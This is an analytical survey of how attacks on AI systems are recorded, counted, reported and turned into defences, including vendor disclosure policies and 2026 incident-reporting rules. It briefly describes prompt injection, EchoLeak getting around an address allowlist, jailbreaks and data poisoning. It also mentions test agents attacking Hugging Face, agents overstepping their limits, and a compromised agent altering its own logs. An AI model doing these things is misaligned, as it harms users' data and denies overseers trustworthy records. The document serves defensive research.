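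More elaborate versions of the method can allow for some of these problems. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used one, mainly to deal with incomplete notes on which sources had reported each incident, and estimated that existing records contain 53% to 72% of fatal incidents on that route. For attacks on AI, the most helpful addition would be a source that does not depend on the press, such as companies' confidential security logs. With only news-based catalogues, the estimated total is best read as a rough minimum, provided the historian has merged duplicates correctly.

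### Optimised attacks in papers, simple ones in incident files

Attackers in research papers calculate gradients or run thousands of automated attempts, while those in incident files, the other main kind of record, mostly use simple tricks. In four of the six cases that Tuovinen and Halunen accepted, users provoked Tay, typed instructions to a Twitter bot, slightly reworded posts to evade Facebook's fact checks, or uploaded many versions of a video to get past TikTok's moderation.

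Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers need nothing better than simple tricks. They found no incident in the AI Incident Database that had resulted from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. They found that most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the phishers had used easy tricks known for decades.

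Cost could explain this, since a phisher who wants passwords will use the cheapest method that gets them. Real systems also have several layers. Facebook's spam detector had four, and the upper ones blocked bulk attempts, so an attack that needed thousands of queries might never reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. Researchers seldom consider such costs. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

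The number of queries, which researchers often use to measure the effort an attack takes, can also be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker with little time might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

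Later evidence fits this explanation but adds less than it seems to. In 2026 the OECD's monitor listed a million phishing emails with hidden text, which shows that a very old trick still works on a large scale. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still reports no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients. But for this it cites an earlier statement by Apruzzese and colleagues, not a new search.

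Skilled attacks may also be happening unnoticed. A good adversarial example looks like an ordinary input, and a victim who notices the damage may not know how the attacker caused it. The phishing data can't show whether this happens, because the sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. A page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and call for better forensic methods for recognising adversarial examples.

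Companies may also keep attacks quiet. Tuovinen and Halunen offer four explanations for their short list: few such attacks happen, victims do not report them, the reports are somewhere else, or the search missed them. They assume all four played a part but still think the harm was probably small at the time.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions even from the phishing data. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites what appears to be the same set of more than 9,000 pages as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. It says the pages evaded the detector, whereas the original researchers said only that the detector was uncertain. Much of the disagreement is about whether a technique must involve mathematical optimisation to count as adversarial. Phishers deliberately make changes that mislead models all the time, but there is no public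 proof that they use optimisation to do it.

For spam and phishing up to 2022, the first explanation has better support, since simple tricks demonstrably worked and criminals had little reason to pay for more sophisticated attacks. This explanation may not hold for long, because AI agents can already break more than a third of one collection of published image defences, which makes skilled attacks cheaper. The distinction between simple and skilled attacks also matters less with chatbots, because an attacker can often succeed with ordinary sentences.

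### What researchers publish

Research papers also have gaps. To measure one of them, Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security by their main contribution. After removing duplicates, he had 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 other surveys for which he could calculate a ratio, the average was 2.15 to 1.

The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. A review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, while one on certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews give a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out the black-box review lowers it to 1.10, and leaving out the certified robustness review instead raises it to 1.92. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews may not represent everything researchers produce.

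In Zhang's sample, the balance between attack and defence papers varied by venue. Security conferences and journals published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, while those on AI published 332 and 297. Four leading security conferences each published more papers on attacks, while four leading general AI conferences had slightly more on defences. A historian who searched only the security conferences would find few defences and miss the larger number published at general AI conferences.

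Zhang attributes the surplus of attacks to unequal standards. An attack paper needs to show only one failure, perhaps under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work against many attacks without making the system less useful. He argues that the field should reward defence research more. The count alone does not show that there is too little defence research, since researchers may need to understand attacks before they can stop them. Zhang replies that the gap persisted as the field grew. It narrowed after 2022, but he warns that this may be because recent work takes time to appear in reviews.

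Zhang's scheme counts a paper that breaks thirteen defences as one attack paper, the same as a paper that finds a new way to fool an undefended model. An increase in attack papers therefore does not necessarily mean that defences were tested more.

Companies' defences are even less visible. Zhang quotes a review of model theft whose writers were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of attack. Companies may still have such defences and keep them secret, so a record form should have separate entries for "no published defence" and "no defence".

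## How recorded attacks are used to improve defences

Companies keep many of their defences secret, but some of the ways they use past attacks are public. A developer can use a single well-described attack to write a test, add training examples for a model or change the requirements for the next product. These measures work best against the recorded attack, and their benefit against new attacks is easy to overestimate.

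### Regression tests

Old attacks make good regression tests, which developers repeat after every change to a program to check that a fault they fixed has not come back. AgentDojo, for example, comes with fixed prompt injections that developers can rerun on each new version of an agent. A security blogger did the same on a smaller scale when he replayed his old attacks on Bing Chat after Microsoft's 2023 fix.

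A failed regression test clearly shows that an old weakness is back, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the defence works. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the defence MELON stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but few adaptive ones.

Testers also need more than one run, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. If an old attack still works 5% of the time, a single run misses it 95% of the time. A tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A fixed list of attacks also becomes easier to pass over time, because developers adjust their systems until they pass it and published attacks can end up in the training data of new models.

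### Training on known attacks

Developers can also add old attacks to a model's training data. Lowd and Meek's spam filters recovered after being retrained this way, but the simulated spammer did not then look for new words. The language-model defence MetaSecAlign resisted fixed attacks but not an adaptive search. Adversarial training for image classifiers depends much less on old examples, because it generates new ones at every step.

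Attackers can also exploit the training itself, as in the poisoning of SpamBayes. A developer who trains a model on attack reports from the public takes a similar risk.

### Design requirements

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements. Microsoft had done something similar by 2019. Its catalogue of machine-learning failures had led it to require engineers to produce a threat model before deploying a system.

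A requirement based on a recorded attack can be too specific to that attack. The 2023 leak from Bing Chat suggests a rule that the browser should load content only from approved addresses. Microsoft 365 Copilot had such a rule, but EchoLeak got round it through an approved Microsoft service. A broader rule forbidding approved services to pass data to unapproved addresses would have covered both EchoLeak and the later SearchLeak attack. However, broad rules are harder to test and more likely to block features that customers want.

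### Emulation exercises

In an emulation exercise, a team repeats the steps of a recorded attack against its own organisation. The case studies in MITRE ATLAS suit this because they divide each attack into steps. The virtual-camera test by iProov's red team was similar, using much the same trick as the fraudsters in Shanghai, though the team may not have set out to copy them.

A tabletop exercise is cheaper, because the participants only talk through what they would do. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, runs such exercises for AI failures. In one scenario, a data scientist finds bias in a deepfake detector that people are using to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. This scenario involves a faulty tool rather than an attack, but the same format would work for a prompt injection.

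An exercise of this kind can reveal that nobody knows who is authorised to switch off a model, but it cannot measure how well the model resists attack. Replaying recorded steps also gives defenders an advantage they would not have against a real attacker, because they may know which steps to look for.

### Disclosure followed by a patch

Researchers who find a weakness can report it privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) mentions an example from the coding assistant Cursor. The company patched a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run any code through its agent, even though its disclosure policy, which explains what outsiders may report and how, does not mention AI vulnerabilities.

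A patch may block only the reported attack route, so, like a passed regression test, it can give false assurance. Patching also depends on the company accepting the report. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 (36%) had no public channel for reports. Only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

Vendors that mentioned AI vulnerabilities were much more willing to accept some kinds than others:

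| Reported problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argues in its policy that model security problems do not suit a reward programme because engineers cannot fix them one by one. Anthropic, by contrast, expanded its programme to reward work on safeguards against these problems. Based on this small sample, records of accepted vulnerabilities seem likely to contain far fewer jailbreaks than users find.

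### Vendors' policies compared with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with reported incidents and academic research. They collected 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, and 359 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Removing duplicates and entries that didn't involve vendors in their sample left about 320 incidents. Their abstract gives the number of papers as 260.

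The policies and papers mostly concerned technical attacks, while many of the incidents concerned what models had said. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. This mismatch arises partly because the AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from the news, while security conferences publish attacks. Piao and colleagues put 29% of incidents in categories related to technical vulnerabilities, but that figure combines attacks with failures of systems that were not capable or robust enough, so it is not an estimate of how many incidents were attacks.

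One paper concludes that vendors addressed AI vulnerabilities later than researchers did. The clearest case is model theft. Researchers published an attack in 2016, but the first vendors to explicitly accept reports of such attacks, Google and Microsoft, did so in 2023. The seven-year gap is in the wording of policies, and vendors may have fixed flaws sooner, because a company can accept a report under its general rules, as Cursor did.

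The evidence on prompt injection is less convincing. Piao and colleagues say the software company Asana published the first policy that mentions it, but they date that policy to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. Both dates are doubtful because people began using the term for attacks on language models only in 2022.

The study covers what vendors promise in public. It does not count how many reports led to a repair or how many repairs lasted.

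### What a report should contain

A report is more useful to other developers if it explains why the existing defences failed. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents*, proposed a standard form after asking twelve industry experts what they would want to know:

| Part of the form | Information it asks for |
|---|---|
| Basic details | An incident number, the date, and the reporter and organisation, who can remain anonymous |
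| The AI system | Model type and version, intended use, hidden instructions, and the origin of its data, weights and code |
| The incident | Whether anyone exploited the weakness, its cause, the attacker's intent and access, the type of attack, and the defences in place |
| The consequences | Harm, breaches of regulations, effects on security, and whether other systems are vulnerable |

The form's question about defences in place would fill a large gap in news-based records. But the form has no fields for what the company changed afterwards or whether anyone tested the change. People filing reports could put this in the comments, though many would probably leave it out. These two fields are the most important ones to add for a history of defences.

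Three of the researchers tried the form on existing incidents. They mostly agreed, but had trouble classifying harm and judging whether an attack would work on other systems. Whether an attack would work elsewhere matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to act on a report, but Bieringer and colleagues note that there is no standard way to judge this.

The form has more than 25 questions, which some companies may find too many. Bieringer and colleagues present it as an ideal list and are open to a shorter version. They also consider extending the CVE list of software vulnerabilities instead, but argue that the CVE list is too general and that companies often withhold the data and models readers would need to understand an attack. They suggest giving the details to a trusted third party, so that others can reproduce an incident without the company publishing its model.

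### Why incidents with agents are hard to reproduce

The 2024 form does not cover agents. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what a report on an attacked agent should include. An attack on a classifier may involve one input and one output, whereas an attack on an agent can develop over many steps. They therefore want a record of the whole sequence:

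- **Messages and reasoning:** what the user and the agent wrote, and the text the agent generated while working out what to do.
- **Data and memory:** where outside information came from, and everything the agent read or changed.
- **Autonomy:** what the agent could do without approval, and what it actually did.
- **Tools:** which ones were available, which ones the agent used, and what it sent and received.
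- **Identity and delegation:** whose permissions the agent was using, and who or what gave it the task.
- **Other agents:** which ones took part, and what they sent one another.

Detailed records of an attack matter because developers need to reproduce it to test a repair. An agent chooses its tools and sources while it works, so the combination that made an attack possible may never have occurred in testing. A malicious web page may have changed by the time investigators look at it. The combination can also be unsafe even when each component works as intended.

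An agent may act differently even when given the same inputs. Suppose an attack depends on 20 decisions in a row, and each has a 95% chance of being repeated when investigators replay the attack. If the decisions are independent, the whole sequence will repeat about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A failed replay after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, unless investigators know how often replays succeeded before the repair.

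Keeping all this information also creates problems. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but an attacker who plants false memories gradually may go unnoticed for longer. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a compromised agent could alter its own logs, and that someone might attack a company just to force it to disclose confidential information in a report.

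They recommend separating the evidence a company keeps from the part it discloses. For standardised reports, they prefer broad categories to written accounts, because a detailed story can identify the people involved. But reports without written accounts would be much less useful to historians. In the published case studies of Tay and MathGPT, for example, the developers' response appears in the written account.

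### Should reporting begin with security?

McGregor founded the AI Incident Database in the hope that companies and governments would also collect and share incidents. He now writes that this has not happened as he hoped, and he blames liability. An honest internal account of how a product hurt someone helps engineers, but a court may order the company to give it to the person suing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Companies that watched that trial might well decide to keep fewer written records.

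McGregor thinks governments face a related problem, because collecting data on harm can expose powerful companies to lawsuits. Security reporting is politically easier, since governments already support the CVE list and most people accept that sharing vulnerabilities helps companies as well as the public. He therefore advises governments to begin with attacks and similar security incidents, label them clearly as such, and extend the system to other harms later.

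The difference in liability is probably smaller than he suggests. If a prompt injection lets a thief take customers' data, the customers may sue, and a candid report on the failed safeguards would help their case. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the details most useful for preventing another incident can be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Definitions are also a problem, because many vendors do not treat jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, and a system that relied on their definitions would miss them.

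One argument for wider reporting is that a security scheme leaves out some harms. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the UK government to learn of new harms through a reporting process instead of the news. Its examples include dangerous advice from AI companions and therapists, which can occur without an attack. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and lists uses for the data, such as testing whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurers.

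*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) criticises the AI Incident Database and similar projects for leaving out vulnerabilities and near misses. This is not quite fair to the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports of near harm and has a separate category for issues. But its editors depend on public sources, so they may not learn of a near miss that only the company involved knows about.

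McGregor's proposal to start with security would clearly help the study of attacks, because attacks make up only a few per cent of general incident databases and investigators need details about the attacker that a form for other harms would not include. Starting with security is less attractive as a way to reduce AI harm overall, because many people could be hurt before governments reached the second stage.

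Supporters of reporting also disagree about whether it should be voluntary. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Ten members of the US House of Representatives then wrote in September 2026 that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a compromise that would make reports mandatory for the most serious events, such as deaths, and voluntary for near misses.

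### Reporting rules in late 2026

The main schemes treat an attack that did no harm very differently:

| Scheme | Status | Reporting | Attack without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Mandatory for serious incidents with high-risk systems | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Mandatory for the most serious cases | Probably not covered |
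| H.R. 9333 | Bill in the US Congress | Voluntary | The weakness would count as a "flaw" |
| OECD framework | International guidance | Voluntary | May count as a "hazard" |
| MITRE's sharing site | Operating | Voluntary and confidential | Covered if malicious |

Pustozerova and colleagues explain that a security breach alone does not trigger the reporting duty in Article 73, so flaws such as EchoLeak fall outside it unless they lead to serious harm. The Digital Omnibus, a recent set of amendments to the Act, postponed the other requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for the rest. These appear to include the rules on keeping logs, so a company could have to report an incident while the law does not yet require it to keep the evidence. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's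 AI Office.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the proposed FRONTIER Act would replace state safety laws for the most powerful models, including California's SB 53, with federal rules. It would also require developers to report safety incidents.

H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), was before the House from 18 June 2026. Under the bill, NIST would set up a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) counts a weakness as a flaw even if nobody has exploited it. A much stricter competing proposal would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous incidents, including the theft of a model's weights, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs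 on artificial intelligence*.

In October 2026, without waiting for Congress, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Hoefer explains that the new category of "control incident" covers agents that overstep their limits on their own. Behaviour that an attacker caused through prompt injection belongs in a different category. Separating the two should make attacks easier to count, provided investigators can tell them apart.

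The OECD's common reporting framework has no legal force, but McGregor credits it with prompting two international bodies to work on incident standards. MITRE's scheme, which appears to have opened in April 2025, lets companies report incidents confidentially. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* lists model tampering and malicious data among the events it covers, but also voice cloning, which is usually a misuse of AI rather than an attack on it.

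Large developers have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, though the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear exactly how the agreement is used. Confidential sharing may encourage companies to report attacks they would never publish. Outsiders will learn little from it unless the organisers release at least some totals or anonymised cases.

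### How far the aviation comparison holds

Supporters of AI incident reporting often cite aviation as an example. Bieringer and colleagues cite research that credits the careful study of incidents with reducing casualties, and McGregor attributes much of aviation's safety record to such study. This is plausible, but aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved, so the fall in casualties alone does not show how much reporting contributed.

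Aviation reporting works for several reasons. EU Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reports, requires identifying details to be removed, and protects people who report honest mistakes from punishment. Professional investigators look for causes. Many airlines fly the same type of aircraft, so a finding from one accident can lead to repairs across the world.

AI companies could adopt some of this. Protecting people who report mistakes would help with the fear of liability, and one repair to a shared model can protect many users, as it can with a shared type of aircraft. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) goes further and argues for a legally required system for AI, which it treats as a security-critical sector like aviation and nuclear power.

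The comparison with aviation is much weaker for deliberate attacks, because attackers adapt to repairs, while ice on a wing does not adapt to better heating. A detailed public report can also teach other attackers the method. Aviation itself handles hijacking and sabotage partly under separate, more secretive rules. For AI attacks, it may be safer to share the details with other defenders first and publish them after the repair.

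A defence's success is also harder to measure when attackers adapt. Suppose attackers succeed 100 times a month, 60 of them with the same trick, and developers learn from a catalogue how to block it. Successes with that trick fall to zero. If the attackers who relied on it give up, 40 successful attacks a month remain. If they all switch to another trick that works as well, the total is still 100. A study that counted only repeats of the recorded trick would show complete success in both cases.

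McGregor describes wide use of the AI Incident Database by researchers and engineers but offers no evidence that it has reduced repeat attacks. The studies that coded incidents by cause and remedy did not measure this either. H.R. 9333 would require an assessment of whether voluntary tracking of AI incidents is useful and worth the cost. A good assessment would compare similar companies that did and did not use a catalogue, before and after it became available, and count every successful attack, including those that used a new method.
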